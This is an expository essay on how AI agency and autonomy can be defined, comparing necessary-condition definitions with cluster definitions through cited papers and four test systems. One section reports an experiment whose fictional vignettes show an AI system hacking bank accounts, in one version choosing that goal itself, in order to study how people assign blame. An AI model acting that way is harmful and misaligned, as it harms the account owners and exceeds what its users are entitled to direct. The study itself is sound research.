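# Defining agency and autonomy in AI systems: necessary conditions or clusters of properties

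## What is being defined, and what are the two forms of definition?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is, roughly, a system that acts in pursuit of goals, and its autonomy is the degree to which it acts without outside direction or supervision. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without settling on one meaning. The word became commercially important when developers began connecting large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text) to tools such as web browsers and code editors. Companies now sell these systems as agents, evaluators rate how autonomous they are, and regulators have to decide which rules apply to them.

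"AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process and tool use. A payroll program that runs unattended arguably meets OpenAI's definition, but it fails Anthropic's because it contains no language model. In its guidance on the EU AI Act, the European Commission acknowledges that the term has no legal definition and that people apply it to different kinds of artefacts.

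Definitions of agency also differ in form. Some list conditions that every agent must meet. Others list properties that count towards agency, none of which is required. The choice between these forms determines which systems qualify as agents and what an evaluator has to measure.

### Constructs, indicators and rubrics

Agency is a construct, an attribute that people cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. Political scientists similarly infer how democratic a country is from its elections, courts and press. An indicator is an observable feature or score that serves as evidence of the construct or as part of it.

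In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a sequence of steps from political science for this kind of inference. Researchers start from a broad idea with all its competing meanings, narrow it to an explicit definition, choose indicators and state how the indicators combine. Only then do they write instructions for raters and collect scores. The paper's example is text that demeans social groups. That phrase is too broad to count directly, so an evaluator would first choose the groups, then choose linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and ask raters to count the occurrences. An evaluator who skips the definition still makes these choices, but within the raters' instructions, where outsiders can hardly contest them.

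The definition must also specify how the indicators relate to the construct. Indicators can be effects of the construct, as a high thermometer reading is an effect of a fever, or parts of it, as savings and property are parts of a household's wealth. If an AI system tries a second route after its first one fails, its persistence may be an effect of some underlying capacity, or it may be part of what "agency" means. These two readings call for different ways of checking a score.

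A rubric is a written guide for raters that lists the properties, the levels for each, and the evidence required for each level. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, published 28 rubrics for behavioural traits such as risk aversion and conscientiousness. Each has seven levels, from −3 to +3, with examples that show a human or a language model how to apply them. The traits come largely from research on people, and it is uncertain how well they transfer to AI systems. For instance, psychologists distinguish a person's need for power from the value they place on it, but Romero and colleagues leave open whether that distinction holds for artificial agents.

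Evaluators often work from definitions that their colleagues would dispute. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition. Most benchmarks (61.2%) treated their subject as a composite of several abilities, and the paper gives "agentic capabilities" as one example.

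### Agency against autonomy

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, but what else it requires is disputed. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) say it requires the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, to mean any impetus for action, because some philosophers deny that machines can intend anything. They define autonomy separately, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

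Two of their examples show that agency and autonomy can vary separately. One agent can call only a calculator, but it runs all day in the background without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. Another has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) turn the same contrast into two axes for designers in regulated fields. A system that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, monitored by a supervisor, ranks high on autonomy and fairly low on agency. A system that updates official records whenever an operator triggers the step ranks high on agency and low on autonomy. Their agency axis measures what a system can perceive and affect, which is a weaker requirement than pursuing goals, so the record-updating system can reach the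 top of the axis even though the operator makes every decision.

Other papers count autonomy as a component of agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists it as one of four properties that make up agency, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities, the last of which is autonomy, defined as the capacity to exercise the other six, such as planning and learning, more or less without external control. On these accounts, a gain in autonomy is already a gain in agency, so an evaluator who adds an autonomy score to an agency score counts autonomy twice.

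Autonomy has two sides, freedom from direction and freedom from supervision. In an example from Chai and Railton, a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi makes split-second decisions without consulting anyone. The taxi acts without supervision on the way, but takes direction about where to go.

### Model and system, capacity and tendency

A language model is a component, and under the EU AI Act it becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The boundary matters legally because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, laws of this kind are meant to place separate duties on model providers and system providers.

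What is being defined matters just as much for definitions of agency, because the same model can gain or lose properties when its surroundings change. Safin and Balta describe five steps. At the lowest, the model reasons and drafts from text a person supplies. Designers can then give it safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, the ability to write drafts that a person can still amend, and finally the ability to make payments or submit filings that are hard to undo. On their account, a new tool raises agency only if it lets the system do something on the task at hand that it could not do before.

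How autonomous an agent is also depends on its permissions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent is technically able to do and another for what the company allows it to do. The permission rating cannot exceed the capability rating, and within that limit the company sets it according to risk, reversibility and accountability. A highly capable agent may therefore still have to wait for a person's approval. We cannot fully say whether a given model is an agent, or how autonomous it is, until someone specifies its tools, permissions and supervision.

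A system's abilities also differ from its tendencies. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call systematic tendencies in behaviour "propensities". In their example, a system can assign staff to tasks in the most productive way but has a bias about age or gender, so it produces poor assignments when those factors are present.

More ability at a task does not lower the chance of success, while a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15 against $10 and $5, but both a reckless system and an overcautious one would miss it. A readiness to act without asking may well also be too weak or too strong, in which case a high score on autonomy would not mean a better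 system.

Policy documents already distinguish between a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for AI requires model providers to consider all three. Propensities include a tendency to hallucinate, and affordances are the conditions under which a model operates.

### An experiment that varied only autonomy

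In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and the owners lose money. In their second study, about 160 participants each read one of three versions and rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI system had each caused the loss.

| Condition | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the means | Mean rating, user | Mean rating, AI |
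|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | User | User | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Medium agency | User | AI | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| High agency | AI | AI | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Carro and Lagnado label their conditions "agency", but state that they use "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency they vary. The system's efficacy, its generality and the complexity of its goals stay the same throughout. This causes no problem within the experiment, but a legislator who reads that people hold AI systems with more agency more responsible might apply the finding to a system that has been given powerful new tools but still asks permission for every step, a kind of system the experiment does not include.

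Even as a finding about autonomy, the result is narrower than the labels suggest. The AI chose its own goal only in the high condition, yet causality ratings did not differ significantly between the medium and high conditions. The low and medium conditions differed in the user's request as well as in autonomy, since the user orders a crime in one story and makes an innocent request in the other. Carro and Lagnado observe that participants gave the higher rating to whichever party acted knowingly and on purpose. Intention may therefore explain part of the shift in ratings.

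Participants' answers also changed when the story separated the model from the rest of the system. In a further study, the researchers retold the low and medium stories with the AI system in two parts, a language model that plans and an "agentic tool" that carries out the plan. In the medium story, the tool received a mean causality rating of 78.4 and the language model 68.7. The user's rating fell to 25.0, from 50.9 in the earlier version, although the user had done nothing different. In the low story, the split made little difference. These results come from British and American participants judging one fictional kind of crime, so they don't show how a court would decide, but they do show that the description of a system can alter people's judgement of the humans involved.

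### The two forms in plain logic

A necessary condition is a property that every instance of a concept must have. Being a mammal is necessary for being a dog, but it is not enough, since cats are mammals too. A sufficient condition is a property that is enough by itself to make something an instance of the concept. Being a spaniel is sufficient for being a dog, though many dogs are not spaniels.

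In the first form of definition, an agent must have A, B and C. A system that lacks any of these is not an agent, but a system with all three might still lack some further requirement. To settle every case, the definition must add that the three together are sufficient, so something is an agent if and only if it has A, B and C. Zheng and colleagues come close to this form when they define an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons, plans and takes actions to achieve goals, and that "may improve through learning". The word "may" makes learning optional rather than a condition.

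Under the second form, the cluster definition, a system qualifies if it has enough of the properties A, B, C, D and E. If any three are enough, a system with A, B and C qualifies, and so does one with C, D and E, even though they share only C. Five properties, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations, and 16 of them include at least three properties. Only four combinations would qualify under a rule that required A, B and C and ignored D and E.

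The cluster form still has a necessary and sufficient condition, which is having at least three of the five properties, but there is no single property that every agent must have. This depends on the threshold. If the rule required all five, it would be the same as the first form, and if it required only one, each property would be sufficient alone. Chai and Railton use reasoning similar to the cluster form when they see little reason to deny a robotic vacuum cleaner some claim to being an agent, because it has several of their seven capacities.

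A definition can also combine the two forms, for example by requiring A and any two of the remaining four properties. Most of these properties come in degrees, so every version must specify how much of a property counts as having it.

### Four test cases

Four simple systems, each with a fixed description, are useful for comparing definitions.

The first is a thermostat that someone sets to 20 °C. It measures the air temperature and switches the boiler on at half a degree below the target and off at half a degree above. It works through the winter with nobody watching, keeps no record of earlier days and never changes the target.

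The second is a chat model without tools. A person types a message and the model, a large language model, returns text, such as a joke, a travel plan or a working computer program. It cannot look anything up, run the program it has written or send a message to anyone else. It produces nothing until a person writes, and each conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones.

The third case is a coding agent. It may contain the same language model, but it has access to a software project. When a programmer asks it to repair a fault, it reads the files, drafts a plan, edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, it revises its work and tries again. It takes these steps without asking, but it has to wait for the programmer's approval before it deletes a file, installs new software or publishes changes to the copy that the whole team uses.

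The last is a script of a few lines that an administrator wrote years ago. The computer's scheduler starts it at two o'clock every night, and it moves every file older than thirty days from one folder to an archive. It contains no language model and follows the same instructions each time. Nobody approves or watches the moves. If the archive disk is full, the script stops and leaves an error message.

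## Which necessary conditions have been proposed for agency?

Lists of necessary conditions for agency tend to grow, because critics find systems that meet the conditions without seeming to be agents, and someone then adds a condition to exclude those systems. Authors also start from different examples. Computer scientists usually begin with software and robots, whereas philosophers, as van Lier points out in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (2023), have mostly treated the human being as the standard agent.

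### Perceiving, acting and persisting

A 1995 textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as a robot's arm. They offered the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to sort the whole world into agents and non-agents.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that this definition excludes too little. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every computer program senses and acts, and so counts as an agent. To distinguish agents from mere programs, they looked for what people, animals, mobile robots and software agents have in common.

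They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. The goals in that agenda can come from evolution or from a designer. A payroll program is not an agent because its output does not normally affect what it takes in later, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent either, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might be.

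Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995) proposed a weak notion of agency that includes autonomy, sensing and acting, and communication with other agents. Their strong notion adds that designers describe or build the system using concepts normally applied to people, such as belief and intention. Franklin and Graesser treat communication, learning and the ability to move between machines as optional properties, each of which defines a subclass of agents.

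Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004) require an agent to have interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. This means that the agent and its environment can affect each other, the agent can change its state without an outside trigger, and it can change the rules by which it does so. Floridi and Sanders do not require mental states. They also hold, as List notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we analyse it. For example, a program that learns to play noughts and crosses looks adaptive to its opponent, but a programmer who can read all its code may see only fixed instructions.

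### Making oneself and one's own goals

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009) thought that most definitions of agency took for granted the features that make something an agent. They proposed three conditions. Individuality means that the system itself defines the boundary between it and its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what it does. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall being knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by its own norms. On this account, even a very simple cell can qualify as an agent, because it maintains itself and its activity can succeed or fail at keeping it going.

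*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) uses a regress to argue for individuality, the condition that an agent must separate itself from its surroundings. If an outside agent had to draw a system's boundary, that agent would need a boundary too, which a further agent would have to draw, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must draw their own boundaries, but not that all must. Machines, for example, could be agents even if engineers drew their boundaries.

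Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to large language models. A language model fails individuality because its own activity neither produces nor affects it. Once training ends, processing a conversation does not change the model. It fails normativity because it does not generate its own goals. It partly fails interactional asymmetry because a person's prompt starts and steers each exchange. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a chat model is closer to a "library-that-talks" than to an agent.

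They accept that this verdict depends on a theory of what the mind is. They write that if the mind is essentially a system that draws inferences from representations of the world, it is difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. Their own theory ties agency to living bodies and self-maintenance, so someone who rejects that theory has little reason to accept the conditions.

### Responding to changed consequences

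*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if its actions had different effects. The paper uses this condition because agents act for the effects they expect. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any valve, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

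Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. A clockwork toy that always turns right would have done just as well as the mouse before the change, but afterwards it would keep turning right.

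Experimenters can therefore look for agency by changing how one part of a system works and recording which other parts adjust. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments reveal which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its objectives. The assumptions matter because the procedure wrongly treats a human and a robot as one agent when they share an objective.

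Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

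Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn this idea into three conditions for what they call functional agency. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. It does not have to choose the objective itself, so functional agency concerns only how a system pursues a goal. The normativity condition of Barandiaran and his co-authors also covers where the goal comes from.

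Each of the three conditions has levels, so the conditions set a minimum for agency and can also be used to rank the systems that meet it. In the paper's comparison, a language model has learned only which responses tend to go with which prompts, an autonomous car can model what braking will do, and a person can also imagine what would have happened if they had braked earlier. A thermostat fails two of the three conditions because it has no model of outcomes and does not adapt.

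### Intentional agency as a condition for free will

List proposes three conditions for free will, the first of which is intentional agency. An intentional agent acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things should be. A system with free will must also have alternative possibilities to choose from and causal control over its actions. List takes these conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning, to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will.

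Causal control requires that the agent's beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. A committee member's intention to vote yes controls the raising of their arm if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances. A sleepwalker who causes an accident does not meet the conditions, however complicated the movements were.

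Nobody can observe a belief directly, so List proposes an explanatory test. If we can explain a system's behaviour well by attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have evidence that it is an intentional agent. He compares this evidence with a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. On this basis he finds good reasons to view many AI systems as agents.

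He discusses the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. He replies, following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, that an accurate internal representation of the world would help a model predict text, so training may produce something that plays the role of belief. Whether training has done so is largely an empirical question.

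### A necessary condition that engineers can measure

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose one condition that they say is necessary but not sufficient for agency. It concerns how a system turns input into output, whether the system consists of silicon or living neurons.

They distinguish three classes of system. A Class I system has no memory, and its output at time *t* is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise: *R(t)* = *α(t)I(t)* + *ε(t)*. The factor *α* can vary over time but does not depend on the input. A Class II system applies a fixed transformation, *T*, which can take past inputs into account. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes after each output, according to a rule *G*:

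*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ, and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

Only Class III systems meet the condition. Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class and fed each device a varying signal. They plotted output against input to look for loops, which are a sign of memory because they show that the same input produces different outputs depending on what came before. They also measured how strongly each device responded in successive short time windows and how far its output lagged behind its input.

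| Class | Simulated device | Plot of output against input | Strength of response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Switch representing a thermostat | No loop | Constant | None |
| II | Memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past voltage | Stable loop | Settles to a constant | Small and constant |
| III | Memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity | Loop that drifts | Changes over time | Grows |

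If the condition is necessary, a system that fails the test is not an agent, however impressive its behaviour, but a system that passes may not be one either. The self-adjusting memristor passes, for example, but Kagan and colleagues do not claim that it learns, let alone that it has goals. A system can also fail because the experiment was inadequate. The adaptive device's response became clearly stronger only after 30 to 40 seconds, so a shorter test might have misclassified it.

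Kagan and colleagues have not tested an AI system, and it is unclear how they would test a language model, because text has no obvious equivalent of signal strength or lag. A language model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, but each reply becomes part of the input for the next one. One researcher could describe this as a fixed rule with memory, which is Class II, and another as a rule that changes with the system's own output, which is Class III.

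The classes are hard to apply even to simple devices. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. The thermostat among the four test cases switches the boiler on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. At 20 °C the boiler may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature last crossed, so the thermostat has a small memory and seems to belong in Class II, though it fails the condition in either class.

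### Four systems under three definitions

The four test cases show how much these definitions differ. Franklin and Graesser judge whether thermostats are agents, as do Kenton and colleagues, and Barandiaran and Almendros judge whether language models are. The other verdicts below follow from applying the definitions to the descriptions of the systems.

| System | Franklin and Graesser | Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | Kenton and colleagues |
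|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent by itself |
| Chat model without tools | Not an agent | Not an agent | Open to argument |
| Coding agent | Agent while it works | Not an agent | Agent if it adapts during the task |
| Nightly script | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent by itself |

Franklin and Graesser's definition includes the thermostat and excludes the chat model, although the chat model can write a computer program and the thermostat can only flip a switch. The thermostat reads the temperature itself all winter, and its switching affects the next reading. The chat model runs only when a person supplies input, and then stops. The coding agent qualifies because it reads files and test results, and its edits change the results it reads next.

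The nightly script comes closer to being an agent than the payroll program. The files it moves are no longer in the folder the next night, so it affects what it finds later. It doesn't qualify only because it stops between runs. Franklin and Graesser count Sumpy, a program that wanders through a file system compressing and backing up files, as an agent because it keeps running. If we treat the script and the computer's scheduler as a single system, that system also runs continuously and has a much better claim to be an agent.

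All four systems fail the conditions of Barandiaran and his co-authors. None of them produces or maintains itself, and each takes its goals from someone else. A coding agent can revise its plan many times, but its goal is still to fix a fault that the programmer chose.

The script fails the causal definition for the same reason as the thermostat. If someone altered the archive so that it deleted every file it received, the script would keep sending files. The coding agent might meet the definition. If edits in one folder stopped taking effect, the agent would see the test fail again and might look for another place to make the repair.

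The chat model is harder to judge. Its policy is fixed after training, so Kenton and colleagues' general remark about finished policies would rule it out as an agent. But if a person tells it that tables do not display on their phone, it will probably switch to plain sentences, which looks like adapting to a change in what its output achieves. The answer depends on whether "policy" means the fixed parameters or the behaviour within a conversation.

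### What speaks for necessary conditions

Definitions that set necessary conditions make it clear which systems are not agents. Anyone who accepts the normativity condition can rule out a system just by showing that it does not generate its own goals. This is convenient for a regulator who has to say which systems a rule covers.

Necessary conditions also prevent a surplus of one property from making up for the absence of another. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models match or beat people on many professional examinations, but deny that the models are agents. On their view, no examination result could make up for a lack of goals of one's own. If such goals are essential to agency, this is the right result, and adding up scores for different properties would hide it.

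Another advantage of proposing necessary conditions is that one counterexample can refute them. José Brustoloni's 1991 definition required an agent to act in the real world, which excludes all software, so a single clear case of a software agent refutes that condition. A person whose body cannot move is still an agent, so a definition should require a capacity to act rather than actual movement. An analysis of correlations could miss a necessary condition if every system in the sample met it.

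Counterexamples can also show that a condition is not sufficient. Franklin and Graesser object that if perceiving and acting were enough for agency, every program would be an agent. But a counterexample refutes a definition only for people who agree that the definition misclassifies the case. When Franklin and Graesser found that their own definition included thermostats, they kept the definition and accepted that thermostats are agents.

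### Rival lists and conditions that depend on the observer

The lists exclude each other's central examples. Franklin and Graesser wrote their definition largely to identify software agents, but the conditions proposed by Barandiaran and his co-authors exclude the software agents now in use. A 1990s definition from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described software agents as programs that hold dialogues and negotiate, which would exclude a bacterium. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition, including their own, grew out of the examples its author had in mind. If so, a counterexample from another field will rarely persuade anyone.

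A defender of necessary conditions can reply that the lists define different things under one name. Miehling and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing autonomy about means from autonomy about ends, and Barandiaran and Almendros often use "autonomous agency" for the property they deny to language models. A coding agent can then have agency under one list and lack it under another without contradiction. This reply removes much of the conflict, but the defender must give up the claim that any one list states what agency is.

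Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, split the conditions of Barandiaran and his co-authors into four (a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having goals, and adapting) and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a prior choice by the observer. An observer can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways. The observer can also say that a broken thermostat whose output always sets a room to 20 °C has the goal of keeping it at 20 °C, or even that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A working thermostat can be described as adapting, because its output changes with the temperature, or as following a fixed rule, because the same temperature always produces the same output. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

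Kagan and colleagues answer that this view would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That is a reason to dislike the conclusion, but it doesn't identify an error in the argument. Their own test also requires choosing what counts as a system's memory and what counts as its rule.

Kenton and colleagues have a better reply, because they accept that their method finds agents only relative to the variables the researcher includes. They advise choosing variables that the researcher knows how to measure and change. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people can still measure it. Two evaluators who agree on the variables can reach the same verdict, provided they report their choice.

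Many of the conditions are also matters of degree. A system can run for a second or a year, and its goals can be more or less its own. Franklin and Graesser admitted that their definition "must fail around the edges" because concepts about the real world have fuzzy boundaries. Anyone who applies these conditions therefore has to set a threshold and defend it, as they would with a cluster definition.

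### The thermostat problem

Thermostats satisfy loose conditions for agency. Most people do not regard thermostats as agents, so a definition that includes them seems to have missed something. Defenders of necessary conditions have responded to this objection in several ways.

Franklin and Graesser accept that their definition counts thermostats as agents. They wanted to define the broadest class of agents, and they expected researchers to add properties that pick out useful subclasses, such as agents that learn or plan. Biologists likewise count both bacteria and elephants as living things without treating them as alike. But if thermostats are agents, calling a new AI product an agent conveys very little about it, and the properties that define the subclasses are more informative. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class is probably too large to be useful as it is.

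Russell and Norvig describe their notion of an agent as a tool, so an engineer may treat a thermostat as an agent when this helps design a control system and drop the description when it does not. This is sensible in a textbook, but it does not help an evaluator decide whether a particular system is an agent.

The remaining option is to tighten the conditions. Kenton and colleagues, Miehling and colleagues, and Kagan and colleagues all exclude the thermostat by requiring some form of adaptation. But the same requirement can exclude much more capable systems. A program that has learned to play a game expertly and then stops learning will not adjust if the rules change, so under the causal definition it is generally not an agent either. Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent by including the training process in the system. That also makes the thermostat an agent, because its designers would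 have adapted it to a different heater.

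## What is a cluster definition, and what speaks for it?

If we look for conditions that every agent meets but the thermostat does not, we assume that all agents share one or more properties that make them agents. A cluster definition does not depend on this assumption.

The term "cluster definition" is used for three ideas. Family resemblance is a pattern of overlapping similarities among the things that share a word. A counting rule sets how many properties from a list something must have. A homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together. Someone can accept one of these as an account of agency and reject the other two.

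### Family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. Many games have winners, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Some games take skill and others depend on luck. He found no feature common to all games, only overlapping similarities, like the resemblances in build, eye colour and gait among members of a family.

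In the simplest case, four items have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with the next, but the first and last have nothing in common. Agents might form a similar chain. A bacterium and a coding agent both act on their surroundings, and a coding agent and a chat model can both draft a plan, but a bacterium and a chat model share neither feature.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether everyday categories have this structure. They took six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, and chose 20 items for each, ranging from typical (a chair, for furniture) to doubtful (a telephone). Each of 400 students listed the attributes of six items. An attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's score was the sum of its attributes' weights.

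In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. For fruit, the shared attribute was "you eat it", which is true of many other things. Ranking items by their scores also gave much the same order as earlier ratings of how good an example of its category each item was. The correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean an identical order.

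Many students still felt sure that the members of each category had a lot in common. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of typical members, such as cars and buses for "vehicle", which do share many features. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Similarly, a philosopher who thinks of adult humans when asked about agents will find many properties that look essential.

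These results do not prove that the categories lack a definition. In a later experiment, Rosch and Mervis used pictures of narrower categories, such as cars and chairs, whose members share many attributes. Family resemblance still correlated with typicality, at 0.69 to 0.94. The pattern therefore appears whether or not a category's members have features in common, so finding it among agents would not rule out a necessary condition for agency.

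Family resemblance also gives no way to decide hard cases, because almost anything resembles anything else in some respect. *The Disjunctive Theory of Art* (Longworth and Scarantino, 2010) repeats the philosopher Noël Carroll's observation that an alien carburettor resembles a Rodin sculpture in being a material object. An evaluator who asks whether an AI system resembles a person has the same problem until someone says which resemblances matter and how many are enough.

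### Counting rules and the debate over art

A cluster definition can use a counting rule. Biologists call a group polythetic when its members share many properties from a list but no single property is required of all of them. In some psychologists' theories of concepts, typical properties count for more, and a thing belongs to the category if its weighted total passes a threshold.

Philosophers have debated this form of definition mainly in connection with art. Berys Gaut proposed ten properties that count towards something being art, including beauty, expression of emotion, intellectual challenge, skill in the making and the intention to make art. On his account, an artwork must have at least one of the ten, but no particular one is necessary. All ten together are sufficient, and so are some smaller sets. He did not specify how many properties are enough, and he allowed that some combinations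 leave it undecided whether something is art.

Gaut argued from examples. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* arguably lacks beauty, and Aesop's fables do not convey complex meanings, but both are art. Ancient Egyptian art shows little concern for individuality, is not intellectually challenging and was not intended as art. Gaut still counts it as art because it is beautiful, skilful and complex and belongs to an established form.

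Stephen Davies and Robert Stecker replied that such an account is really a definition, written as a long list of alternatives. If none of the ten properties is necessary, any nine of them must be sufficient, so there are at least eleven ways to be art (the ten sets of nine and the full set). A rule that requires any three of five properties is likewise equivalent to a list of ten sets of three. In *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), Gaut maintained that art, as a cluster concept, cannot be defined.

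Longworth and Scarantino side with the critics about the form but keep most of Gaut's idea. They define a concept *C* by a list of sufficient sets, for example:

*C* if and only if (*P* and *Q* and *R*) or (*Q* and *R* and *S* and *T*) or (*Q* and *W*).

In this example *Q* appears in every set, so nothing can be a *C* without it. The definition still differs from a list of necessary conditions, because *Q* is not enough and several combinations of other properties can complete a set. A cluster definition can therefore include a necessary property. Gaut made one exception to his rule that no property is necessary, holding that every artwork must be the product of an action. Goal pursuit could likewise be necessary for agency, with planning, learning and independence counting towards agency in various combinations.

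The list form also exposes a flaw that Aaron Meskin found in Gaut's conditions. If we add "made on a Thursday" to the ten properties, the enlarged set is still sufficient for being art, some smaller sets are still sufficient, and the new property is not necessary. Gaut's conditions would therefore count it towards being art. Longworth and Scarantino exclude it by admitting a property only if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient without it.

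Their repair does not keep irrelevant properties out of a simple counting rule. Suppose an evaluator lists planning, learning, goal pursuit, independence and "released on a Thursday", and requires any three. A system that plans, learns and was released on a Thursday qualifies, but would not qualify without its release date. The irrelevant property passes the test because the rule itself makes that combination sufficient. To exclude such properties, people must be able to judge which combinations make something an agent before they start counting.

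The main argument for the list form is that it can accommodate counterexamples. An artwork that fails one set of conditions on the list may still meet another. Longworth and Scarantino add that the list explains why rival theories of art all have some appeal, since each may describe properties that help make things art. Similarly, each of the rival lists of conditions for agency might include properties that help make something an agent.

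But an either-or list that keeps a definition from being too narrow is still too broad if any entry in it is too broad. If we define an agent as anything that meets the conditions of Franklin and Graesser, Kenton and colleagues, or Barandiaran and his co-authors, the thermostat is an agent because it meets Franklin and Graesser's conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* also cautions that list-like definitions tend to be unenlightening. Other things being equal, a single account of what artworks have in common explains more. An evaluator may not mind, because a list can classify systems without explaining them, but the objection matters more to someone who wants to know what agency is.

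Borderline cases support cluster definitions less clearly. Longworth and Scarantino count it as an advantage of these definitions that we can be unsure whether a particular set of properties is sufficient, but they acknowledge that lists of necessary conditions can have borderline cases too.

### Properties that causes hold together

The philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters adds that causal processes keep the properties in a cluster together. Members of a biological species, for example, share many traits because they interbreed, have common ancestors and are adapted to the same habitat, although any one member may lack some of these traits. A zoologist who recognises an animal from a few traits can therefore predict many others, which a list of arbitrary properties would not allow.

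Boyd treated his clusters and family resemblance as much the same thing. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomed Boyd's theory but rejected this view. Wittgenstein used family resemblance to contrast words such as "game" with the names of species, and species are Boyd's favourite examples.

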